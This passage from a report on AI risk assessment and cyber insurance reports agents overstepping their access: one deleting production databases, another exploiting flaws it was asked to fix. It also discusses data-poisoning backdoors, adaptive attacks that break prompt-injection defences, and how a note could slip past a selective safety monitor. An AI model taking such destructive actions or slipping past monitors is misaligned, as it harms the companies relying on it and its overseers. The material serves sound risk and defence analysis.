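Adding up the risks of separate data sources can also fail. Suppose a developer buys text from five suppliers, and one attacker has planted 50 documents with the same trigger in each collection. A test model trained on any one collection would probably behave normally, since even 100 documents failed. The training data for a model trained on all five would contain 250. Each supplier's separate effect is close to zero, so nearly all of the risk is an interaction effect.

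The experiment tested only three doses, so it shows only that this attack began to work somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The rise in that range could be a sudden step or a steep slope.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a partly trained model on text that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also used fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for a particular use, to teach a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This result is probably the most relevant to a company that customises a model with its own files, because its training set is small enough for a few hundred bad examples to seem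 like a large share.

However, these were simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive later safety training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model is also small compared with today's leading systems. The results are strong evidence that the poisoned share is a poor measure of risk over the range they tested, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents would compromise a commercial product.

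### What another attempt adds

An attacker whose first malicious document fails can usually send another. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

After 100 attempts this is 63%. But a success rate of 1% could also mean that one target in a hundred always fails and the other 99 never do, in which case trying again achieves nothing. A "target" here could be a particular task, or a particular set-up of the office assistant. The table also includes a case between these extremes:

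| Attempts on each target | Every target fails 1% of the time | One target in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | One target in a hundred always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |

A single round of testing would give the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, evaluators have to attack each target repeatedly and report both the average and how the successes are distributed.

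The expected number of successes does add up. After 100 attempts it is one per target in every column, so if each success costs £1,000, the expected loss per target is £1,000. The expected loss differs between columns when only the first success causes damage. If that success leaks a contract at a cost of £100,000, the expected loss per target after 100 attempts is £63,400, £10,000 or £1,000, depending on the column.

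None of these curves has a threshold. In the first column the risk rises a long way, but each attempt adds slightly less than the one before, so multiplying the 1% by the number of attempts overstates the chance of at least one success.

Real attempts probably fall between full independence and perfect correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated attacker achieved about 74% of its goals in a single run against the unprotected model. If runs were independent, two runs would achieve 93% of the goals at least once. With the correlation they measured between runs, two would achieve only about 81%.

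Attackers can also change their approach. Claude Opus 4.5 always installed Xie and colleagues' harmful skill after a favourable security review, and never without one. Defenders may therefore learn almost nothing about one kind of attack from hundreds of failures of another.

The risk also depends on the price of an attempt. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend £10 on attacking a company whose assistant fits the first column. At £1 an attempt, the attacker can try ten times and has a 9.6% chance of success. At 1p, the attacker can try 1,000 times and is almost certain to succeed, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The company can reduce this risk without improving the model, for example by limiting how many files an outsider may upload in a day.

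### Defences against attackers who respond

Many developers test their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, but an attacker who studies a defence can look for others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). They used human attackers and automated methods that improved each attack based on its results. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but in these tests most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

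For three of the prompt injection defences, they report results on the same benchmark, AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

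Filters did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they did, so secrecy provided only a modest part of the protection that MELON seemed to offer.

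These figures are not forecasts of how often attacks will succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let them see the filter's confidence in each attempt. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much effort that took. Participants in a competition beat every defence included in it, but that result pools the attempts of more than 500 people. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

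An assessor therefore needs to know what share of attackers will adapt. Suppose a company receives 1,000 malicious documents a year and its defence lets through 1% of ordinary attacks and 95% of adapted ones. A fixed test would predict ten successful attacks. If 5% of the documents are adapted, the company should expect:

(950 × 1%) + (50 × 95%) = 57 successful attacks

If the adapted share rises to 20%, the number of successful attacks becomes 198. Each percentage point of adapted attacks adds 9.4 successes, so adaptation raises the risk linearly here. Someone who adds up component risks can account for this by giving ordinary and adapted attacks separate rows. But the adapted share may depend on the defence itself, since attackers have little reason to study a filter that nobody uses.

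Nasr and colleagues show that attackers can adapt, but not how quickly real ones do. Measuring that would require records of attacks before and after companies installed a defence. Their results also don't cover defences that restrict an agent's actions by labelling data, as FIDES does. The twelve they tested all relied on a model resisting the attacker's text or on a check detecting its effects.

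### Loss records that went out of date

Assessors often estimate the frequency of future losses from past losses, but Japan's breach reports in 2026 show how quickly such estimates can become outdated. Companies there must report breaches of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026) says the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a figure of 303 for September and notes that the data exclude financial and telecoms firms.

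| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

An assessor using the previous year's average would have expected about 55 reports in those 16 days. If losses in the earlier FAIR example became about fifteen times as frequent, as the Japanese reports did, the expected loss would rise from £16,000 to £240,000 a year, even though no component had changed.

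The number of reports is an imperfect measure of the number of attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on a single information service that caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. Investigators think attackers used AI in many of the Japanese cases, but the commission's figures don't show how many. Most of these cases don't involve systems built from AI components, but they are relevant because attackers can use the same tools against the document stores, passwords and email accounts around a model.

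British officials' reports changed almost as quickly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The statements may not be about quite the same thing, but they suggest that attacks were already rising while officials said they had not seen a matching increase.

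Attacks can rise suddenly over time without a threshold, so a sudden rise isn't evidence of one. Suppose 1,000 companies are each worth £20 to an attacker. If the cost of an attack falls from £40 to £21, none becomes worth attacking, but if it then falls to £19, all of them do. If the companies' values are instead spread evenly between £0 and £40, each £1 fall in cost makes another 25 worth attacking. A sudden fall in cost could then produce the same surge without any threshold. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how the cost of attacks changed in the weeks before October, and the Japanese data don't include that.

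### Ordinary risk, at a higher speed

Sceptics can reply that none of this is unique to AI. Attackers have always changed their methods when defenders improved, which is why NIST's guidance on ordinary systems includes threat shifting. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks also fits this view. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attackers used automated tools that were fast, persistent and cheap, but noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

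This is good news about which defences work, but less reassuring about the size of the risk, because faster and cheaper attacks mean more attempts. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, with very little instruction, found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes. If a company has left such a flaw unrepaired for years and escaped attack only because nobody looked for it, those years are not evidence that it is safe.

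The description "faster rather than novel" also covers only one autumn's attacks, and may not fit later ones. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find.

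The sceptics have a better argument, which is that much of the change was predictable. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Its chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents three weeks before the agency reported one. The poisoning result also makes one kind of forecasting easier, because a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is a simpler rule than a share that changes with every model. These curves are non-linear, but an assessor who knows their shape can still calculate with them. The NCSC's forecasts were right about the direction of change, but a company setting a budget also needs to know how large the change will be and when it will happen.

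Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that frameworks such as FAIR assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and cannot model rapid changes in capability. An analyst can enter a higher attack frequency in FAIR, so the claim is too strong if it means that FAIR cannot represent one. But the method includes no way to determine when last year's figure has stopped being useful.

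Severity scores may not show a jump in risk. In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, if real attacks began, the threat multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1 and the total from 9.35 to 9.42. Both totals round to 9.4, so the published score would not change.

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models as new incidents, evaluations and results from simulated attacks come in. That applies to tests of whole systems as much as to component scores. A thorough test of the assembled office assistant in June would have found combinations that component reports missed, but it would have measured their risk against attackers as they were in June. Updates to the assistant since then may also have created new dangerous combinations.

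Restrictions on what the assistant can do should stay reliable longer than estimates of how often it will be fooled, because a rule against emailing unknown addresses works as well on the thousandth attempt as on the first. An approval step is less dependable, because an employee who carefully checks ten emails a week may not check a thousand as carefully. Even a safeguard that does not involve a model can therefore weaken as attacks become cheaper and there are more emails to check.

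## Do losses at separate organisations arrive together?

A company can restrict what its own AI office assistant does, but it probably shares the model and the cloud service that runs it with thousands of other customers. If a shared part fails, many of them may suffer losses in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation, and it concerns them more than it concerns any one customer because a single insurer may have to pay hundreds of the claims.

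A provider may suffer an outage or a break-in that affects everyone who depends on it. Attackers may also find a method that works against one company's assistant and reuse it against other companies' assistants that run the same software, even when the provider is running normally.

### A thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing one unit of money in a year. In the first version of this example, the firms fail independently. In the second, every loss comes from one shared provider, which fails in one year out of a hundred and causes a loss at all 1,000 firms. The expected total is 10 units in both versions, because expected losses add up however they depend on one another. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically falls from the average, is about 30 times higher in the second:

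Independent: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 3.1 units

Shared: 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 99.5 units

Suppose one insurer covers all the firms and charges each 0.012 units a year, for a total of 12. To be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, it needs about 7 units of its own money if failures are independent, and 988 if they all come from the shared provider.

The firms themselves have little reason to prefer the first version. Each has a 1% chance of the same loss either way, so paying extra for a less popular provider does not reduce a firm's own risk. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), gives weak private incentives as one reason for governments to get involved in cyber risk.

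The average can also rise if failing together makes each failure worse. Suppose recovery takes twice as long when every firm needs the same few specialists, so each firm loses two units instead of one. The expected total in the second version is then 20, but an assessor who had measured the damage only at a firm that failed alone would predict 10.

### Why the capital does not add

Insurers and their regulators often use value-at-risk to decide how much capital to hold. The 99.5% value-at-risk, which EU insurance rules use, is the smallest amount that covers a year's losses with a probability of at least 99.5%. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. The table adds a third version of the example, in which each firm has a 0.9% chance of failing independently and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared provider causes a loss at all of them:

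| Total loss in a year | Independent | All shared | One-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 | 31 |
| 98% value-at-risk | 17 | 0 | 16 |
| 99.5% value-at-risk | 19 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 99.5% expected shortfall | 20 | 1,000 | 215 |

A measure of risk is subadditive if the capital it requires for a combination of risks never exceeds the total it requires for each risk separately. *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails* (2026) divides the combined requirement by that total. At the 99.5% level, each firm alone would need one unit of capital, because its 1% chance of a loss exceeds the 0.5% that this level allows. The 1,000 firms would therefore need 1,000 units separately. If their risks are independent, pooling reduces this to 19, a ratio of about 0.02. If they share one provider, the ratio is 1 and pooling saves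 nothing. Acerbi and Tasche, in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that the risk of a whole should equal the sum of the risks of its parts only when the causes of loss can all occur together.

Value-at-risk is not always subadditive, so a pool can need more capital than its members need separately. At the 98% level, each firm alone needs no capital because it has a 99% chance of losing nothing, but a pool of independent firms needs 17 units. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) gives an example with two independent risks, each with a 2% chance of losing one unit. At the 97.5% level, neither risk requires capital alone. But the chance that neither causes a loss is 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96%, so together they require one unit.

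Some researchers do not consider this a serious fault. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that value-at-risk is subadditive in most situations that matter. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), when independent losses follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, value-at-risk is subadditive for very large losses only if doubling the size of a loss at least halves its probability. *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) counts the exceptions as an advantage, because they reveal combinations that are worse than their parts. In the 98% example, the pool does need 17 units, and the zeros for the separate firms are misleading.

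The table's last column is harder to defend, because a shared failure that would cost 1,000 units has become possible but is too rare to raise the 99.5% value-at-risk, which is slightly lower than in the independent version. Expected shortfall, which is subadditive, is more than ten times higher. At the 98% level, the fully shared arrangement even has the lowest value-at-risk of the three. An insurer worried about shared AI providers therefore needs to know how large the losses beyond its chosen level could be.

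### How insurers estimate accumulation

Catastrophes that affect many policyholders are too rare for an insurer to estimate from its own claims. It can build an estimate from scenarios instead. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

1. The insurer asks its 1,000 policyholders which providers they use and finds that 400 depend on the same model.
2. It writes a scenario in which that model is unavailable for three days, and gives this a 2% chance of happening in a year.
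3. It estimates that half of the 400 have no fallback and that each of those would lose £50,000. The scenario would cost 200 × £50,000 = £10 million.
4. It simulates thousands of years in which such scenarios happen alongside ordinary, separate claims, and calculates its capital from the range of results.

The scenario adds only £200,000 to the expected annual loss, but the insurer may need up to £10 million available to survive it.

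The size of such a loss depends on the provider's market share, as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's watchdog for threats to the financial system as a whole, points out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Suppose the 1,000 firms divide their business among several providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. If sᵢ is the share of firms that use provider i, the standard deviation of the total loss is:

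99.5 × √(sum of sᵢ²)

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each of which loses one unit if its AI model provider fails, and each provider has an independent 1% chance of failing. The standard deviation of the insurer's total loss is 44.5 units if five providers serve 200 firms each, and 63 units if one provider serves 600 firms and the other four serve 100 each. If all five providers rent computers from the same cloud company, a failure there could affect all 1,000 firms. The insurer may not know about that dependence because its policyholders deal only with the model providers. Different models also tend to make some of the same errors, so an attack that works on one may work on others.

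An insurer also has to assume some correlation between losses that no scenario covers. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is ρ, the standard deviation of total losses is 3.1 × √(1 + 999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 more than triples it, from 3.1 units to 10.4. Claims data would barely reveal so small a correlation, because a given pair of firms would both suffer a loss in about one year in 5,000, compared with one in 10,000 if their losses were independent.

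### Warnings from companies that serve insurers

In 2024 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter warned that an AI vendor could become a single point of failure for all its customers. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI products tend to improve as vendors gain customers and data, which encourages customers to concentrate on a few vendors. Its examples of shared failures include ChatGPT outages that affected thousands of users in 2023 and 2024, and a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, that led to at least 2,300 malicious downloads. The broker does not estimate the cost of these incidents, but it considers the risk measurable if insurers ask detailed questions about how their policyholders use AI.

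CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, said in its briefing for the first half of 2026 that computing, cloud and model providers could act as shared points of failure if AI becomes part of companies' core operations. According to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*, insurers currently treat AI as making familiar losses worse and don't model it as a separate category. Artemis adds that higher losses for insurers are not yet certain. In June, Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud risk still outweighs AI as a systemic cyber threat, says CyberCube* (2026) reported that CyberCube still considered dependence on the cloud the more immediate danger.

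Both companies gain business if insurers worry about accumulation. The mechanism they describe is plausible, but it does not show how many policyholders would lose money if a particular model stopped working. A company that uses AI every day may lose very little in a three-day outage if its staff can do the work another way.

### A costly failure without AI

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed customers' computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the crashes cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. No attacker was involved, and Guy Carpenter found no evidence that AI played a part. The customers were separate organisations with separate security teams, but they had all given the same program extensive access to their machines.

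Guy Carpenter sees a similar danger in AI tools that respond to attacks by disconnecting computers or resetting passwords. These tools also need high-level access and may act without waiting for a person. If one supplier's tool misclassified normal activity as an attack, it could disconnect many customers at once. The comparison shows that a shared failure can be very expensive, but not how likely an AI supplier is to cause one.

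### What financial supervisors add

Several supervisors, which do not sell services to insurers, gave similar warnings in 2026. In a June IMF note, Adrian and colleagues conclude that the main danger is scale, more than new kinds of attack. AI can help attackers find and exploit the same weakness at many institutions within a short time. The ESRB says that cyber incidents in finance have usually stayed local, and that the system's stability depends on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping. According to a summary by the banking trade body UK Finance, the Bank of England is concerned that a break-in at a common provider, or a precautionary shutdown, could disrupt many firms at once.

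*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) warns regulators against favouring a small set of approved AI providers. Such approval looks harmless when a regulator considers firms one at a time. Suppose a regulator moves all 1,000 firms in the example from independent providers to a single better one, which has only a 0.8% chance of failing in a year. Every firm becomes safer and the expected total loss falls from 10 units to 8, but the standard deviation of the total rises from 3.1 to 89.

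Most of this evidence, like CyberCube's, is reasoning about how the financial system is built. The ESRB's three scenarios are hypothetical and have no probabilities attached. Measurements of dependence on particular providers would help, but Adrian and colleagues report that standard metrics are limited and that supervisors' coverage varies between countries. An insurer therefore cannot look up reliable market shares for the formula above.

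Organisations have suddenly lost access to AI at the same time at least once. According to the ESRB, Anthropic suspended some of its most capable models for all customers at once, citing US export controls. Selected institutions had been using these models to find and fix security flaws. The ESRB does not estimate the cost. The November attack in Japan, which led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, shows that an attacker can cause losses at many organisations through one supplier. However, that supplier was an information service, not a model provider. It is hard to find a loss on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage that investigators have traced to a shared AI model.

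### Losses without an intruder

Insurers also have to decide which losses caused by AI their policies cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, explains that most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as an employee gaining unauthorised access to data. But an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. For example, an agent asked to fix security flaws might exploit one, move through the network and expose sensitive data.

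In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases at one software company, PocketOS (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). If thousands of companies used the same agent and an update made it more likely to delete data, an insurer could face many claims for deleted data even without an attack.

MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal reports that most insurers are clarifying how existing cover applies and have not added exclusions. QBE still covers conventional cyber incidents that result from AI-related events. But some executives say parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations.

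The third version of the 1,000-firm example shows why such an exclusion would appeal to insurers. If the insurer stops covering the shared failure, its expected claims fall by only a tenth, from 10 units to 9, but their standard deviation falls from 31 to 3. The policyholders then bear the excluded loss, which is still 1,000 units if it happens and affects all of them in the same year.

### Quiet years and falling prices

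Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that cyber specialists think widespread catastrophic losses directly linked to AI are unlikely in the near term. Snape does not name the specialists but gives a sensible reason: many companies still use agents only in limited or experimental ways. That reason will weaken if companies hand agents more of their essential work.

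Prices also suggest that insurers are not very alarmed. Sellers reported on 6 October that warnings from the head of JPMorgan had not yet affected the price of cyber insurance (*Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, 2026). Global cyber rates fell by 4% in the third quarter, the 13th quarterly fall in a row, according to figures from the broker Marsh in Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026). US rates were flat after a run of falls.

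But insurance prices depend on competition as well as risk. In the same quarter, commercial insurance prices fell 5% overall and property insurance prices fell 10%. Marsh described new competitors and plentiful capital. The fall in cyber prices may therefore be weak evidence of how insurers view AI. Marsh also found underwriters paying closer attention to cyber risks linked to AI and to dependence on suppliers.

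A run of years without a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If the 1,000 firms failed independently, the chance of a year without claims would be about 1 in 23,000, so an insurer would soon learn whether its estimate of 1% was roughly right. But if every loss came from the shared provider, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without a claim. Insurers could cut their prices during that decade, and the chance of losing 1,000 units the next year would still be 1%.

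## Can interactions be found and priced at a bearable cost?

A company has to search for dangerous combinations in advance, because if it waits for losses to reveal them, it may learn of one only through a disaster. If it can afford the search, it can correct an additive estimate by adding a row for each interaction to the list of expected losses. Otherwise, the list will keep omitting important interactions, which strengthens the case for assessing the whole system.

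### How many combinations there are

Suppose an agent has 20 saved notes in its memory, 20 prompts or skills, and 20 tools. Zhang and colleagues, who studied agents that update themselves, count the combinations that take at most one item from each of these three types:

Pairs: 3 × 20 × 20 = 1,200

Triples: 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000

One new note adds 440 more combinations. It can appear with any of the 20 prompts or none, and with any of the 20 tools or none, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 possibilities, minus the one where the note appears alone. An agent that saved one note a day would add 13,200 combinations in 30 days. This count leaves out combinations of items of the same type, such as two notes that do harm only together.

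### Covering every pair with a few tests

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the work because one test of a full configuration tries many pairs at once. For three features of the office assistant, four tests are enough:

| Test | Outsiders can upload | Email needs no approval | Memory is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

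Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the tests cover every setting of every pair. Engineers call this kind of table a covering array. Trying every full configuration would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of components. For the earlier product with ten optional components and 1,024 configurations, six tests can cover every setting of all 45 pairs.

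The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t components grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ × log n, where n is the number of components and v is the number of values each can take. NIST therefore advises testers to keep v below about ten, but says that hundreds of components are manageable. If the agent with 60 items uses exactly one of 20 prompts, one of 20 notes and one of 20 tools at a time, covering every pair takes 400 tests, and covering every triple means testing all 8,000 configurations. If testers can instead switch each of the 60 items on or off separately, ten tests cover every pair.

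Covering pairs still leaves larger combinations untested. None of the four tests in the table has all three features switched on, so they would miss an attack that needs all three. Whether this matters depends on how many factors a typical fault involves.

For ordinary software the answer is encouraging. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes research from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-factor fault might, for example, appear only when an aircraft's altitude is zero and a volume reading is below 2.2. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* attributes 70% to 95% of failures to two interacting variables, and practically all of them to six or fewer. In several studies, testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. Rick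 Kuhn, one of the researchers, called an early summary of six such studies "certainly not conclusive", but NIST has still not seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

### Does the pattern hold for models?

The pattern may come from the way people write programs. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, compared failure data with 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aviation software in a tutorial. The number of factors per condition and the number per fault had similar distributions. Programmers rarely write conditions with seven parts, which would explain why few faults need seven things to be true. A language model has no such conditions in its code, and any word in its input can affect what it does, so the pattern may not hold for it. Zhang and colleagues' results also give some reason for doubt, since on one benchmark, failures that needed three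 updates were almost as common among eligible cases as failures that needed two.

Testing with covering arrays carries over best to the software around the model. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma and Yang, 2025) divides an application into three layers. Traditional testing works on the outer shell and has to be reinterpreted for the layer that assembles prompts, while the model itself needs a new approach. A covering array could probably have exposed the flaw in n8n, where two stages of ordinary software ran a stranger's formula, if the testers had included the unusual form setting among their factors.

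Testers also have to reduce each factor to a short list of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out for continuous inputs such as speed. The text of an uploaded file has no natural list of values. A tester might choose "harmless", "open instruction" and "instruction disguised as company policy", cover every pair, and still never try the wording an attacker uses. Correct results are also harder to define. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that developers struggle to specify how components should interact because models do not guarantee particular outputs.

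Because results vary between runs, each test must be repeated. If a dangerous pair causes a violation in 10% of runs, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it does so in 1% of runs, they need 299. The six tests for ten components then become 174 or 1,794 runs, still far fewer than the 306,176 needed to run every configuration 299 times. After seeing a violation, testers must still find its cause. In the shortest such set of tests, five of the six have six components switched on, so each contains 15 active pairs to investigate. Another component in the same test, such as an approval step, may also hide the failure.

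*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to make runs repeatable by replacing the model with fixed, prepared replies. This helps testers find faults in the surrounding code, but it can't show how the real model would respond to a new combination. Tests also need to cover the choice of model, because, as *AgentAssay* (2026) notes, the same agent can behave very differently with another one. Earlier results therefore become somewhat less useful each time a supplier replaces a model.

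Some evidence suggests that the approach still helps with AI. NIST cites 2023 experiments on automated driving in which testing every combination of three factors revealed every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random testing sometimes missed some. In *TestifAI* (2026), Arif and Hartung used tests with one or two changes to an input to predict how image and language classifiers would respond to three or four changes. Their overall error was below 7%, and they ran the classifiers 60% to 80% fewer times. For an agent, an error of that size could hide most of the risk, because a combination that fails in 2% of runs may still matter.

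Running more tests finds more problems, but each added test tends to find fewer new ones. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) increased the number of test cases for two simulated agent environments from 10 to 100 and kept finding new unsafe patterns of tool use, though the gains shrank as the number rose. It concludes that complete coverage is not achievable in practice.

### Checking combinations as they come into use

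Most of an agent's 9,200 pairs and triples may never affect the same action. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks combinations when the agent uses them. The monitor keeps a graph in which each point is one version of a note, prompt, skill or tool. A link joins two or more points of different types that might influence the same action. After an update, it works like this:

1. The software adds the new item to the graph and looks for related items within three steps.
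2. It proposes links between the new item and its neighbours. A small language model discards the implausible ones, and the graph keeps the rest as predicted links.
3. During a task, the monitor records which items have come into play. Once every item in a link is in play for the same action, a safety checker examines the action and blocks it if it breaks the rules.
4. If the record of the run confirms that the items interacted, the monitor changes the link from predicted to observed, even if the action was safe.

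In the example of Bob and the bank account, a link would join the prompt that authorises Bob to the note that contains the new account. That link would trigger a check only when a task used both.

Zhang and colleagues compared the monitor with a version that checked every action:

| Benchmark | Failures, no checks | Failures, every action checked | Failures, monitor | Actions the monitor checked | Extra time per task, every action / monitor |
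|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 1 | 2 | 33.6% | 104 / 33 seconds |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.1% | 140 / 28 seconds |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 0 | 1 | 24.6% | 81 / 20 seconds |

With the monitor, failures remained in at most 1.27% of eligible cases, but that figure is low partly because failures were uncommon to begin with. The share of failures stopped is a better measure. The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures, or 93%, while checking every action stopped 42. The agents completed their tasks about as often under either system, or slightly more often with the monitor. In addition to the extra seconds per task, the monitor needed 82 to 185 validation runs for each update.

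On AgentDojo, searching four steps from each new item instead of three still left two failures, but raised the share of actions checked to 47.6% and the extra time to 50 seconds per task. Searching only two steps left four failures.

The monitor can detect only the interactions in its graph. The small model may discard a dangerous link, and the graph has no links between items of the same type, so two notes that are harmful together would go undetected unless something else triggered a check. The safety checker also had an advantage in the experiment because it applied the same criterion that the benchmark used to define a failure. A company has no such criterion for its own assistant. The tests used one agent model and no attacker, and someone who understood the monitor might write a note that the small model would discard as irrelevant. The 93% is therefore good evidence that selective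 checking can approach full checking, but weak evidence about how many real attacks either would stop.

### Ways to price what the search finds

Fault trees are the oldest of the methods analysts could use to estimate the risk from a combination. Jackson and colleagues trace their first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst starts with the loss and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the events that could cause it. For a leak through an uploaded file, an "and" gate might join "the filter misses the file" and "the model follows the file's instructions".

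If each happens for 10% of malicious files, multiplying gives 1%, which assumes independence. Engineers correct for shared causes by splitting each failure rate, Q, into a shared part, βQ, and a separate part, (1 − β)Q. The chance that both layers fail is then approximately:

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, this gives 2% + 0.64% = 2.64%. The formula is easy to use, but someone has to measure β. Yang's results for the Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges imply a β just under one half. An analyst who guessed one-tenth would have predicted a joint miss rate of about 1.9%, when the actual rate was 5.2%.

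*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, April 2025) argues that fault trees for component failures are not enough, because engineers cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates and because an AI system can create new ways to fail. The paper's method covers harms to society in general. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible areas of impact, and write a scenario for each serious danger. They assign each scenario to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9.

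Assessors can use an optional grid to consider how each pair of features might interact. For combinations of three or more, they rely on lists of known threats and their own imagination, since checking every combination would take too long. The grid could lead someone to notice that uploads and unapproved email are dangerous together. But the likelihood bands are too coarse for many decisions about fixes. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to even odds, so a 20% risk of a leak and a 12% risk would fall in the same band.

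The final report card shows the highest risk level rather than a total. This avoids adding scores that only rank risks, and it keeps an average from hiding a severe danger. However, a system with ten separate dangers at level 6 gets the same maximum as a system with one. The method is therefore better at prompting a search for interactions than at measuring how much risk they add.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, published in July, score the route that a failure takes through a system. A path might begin with corrupted data, continue through a bad decision and a late review, and end in a harmful action. Its score is:

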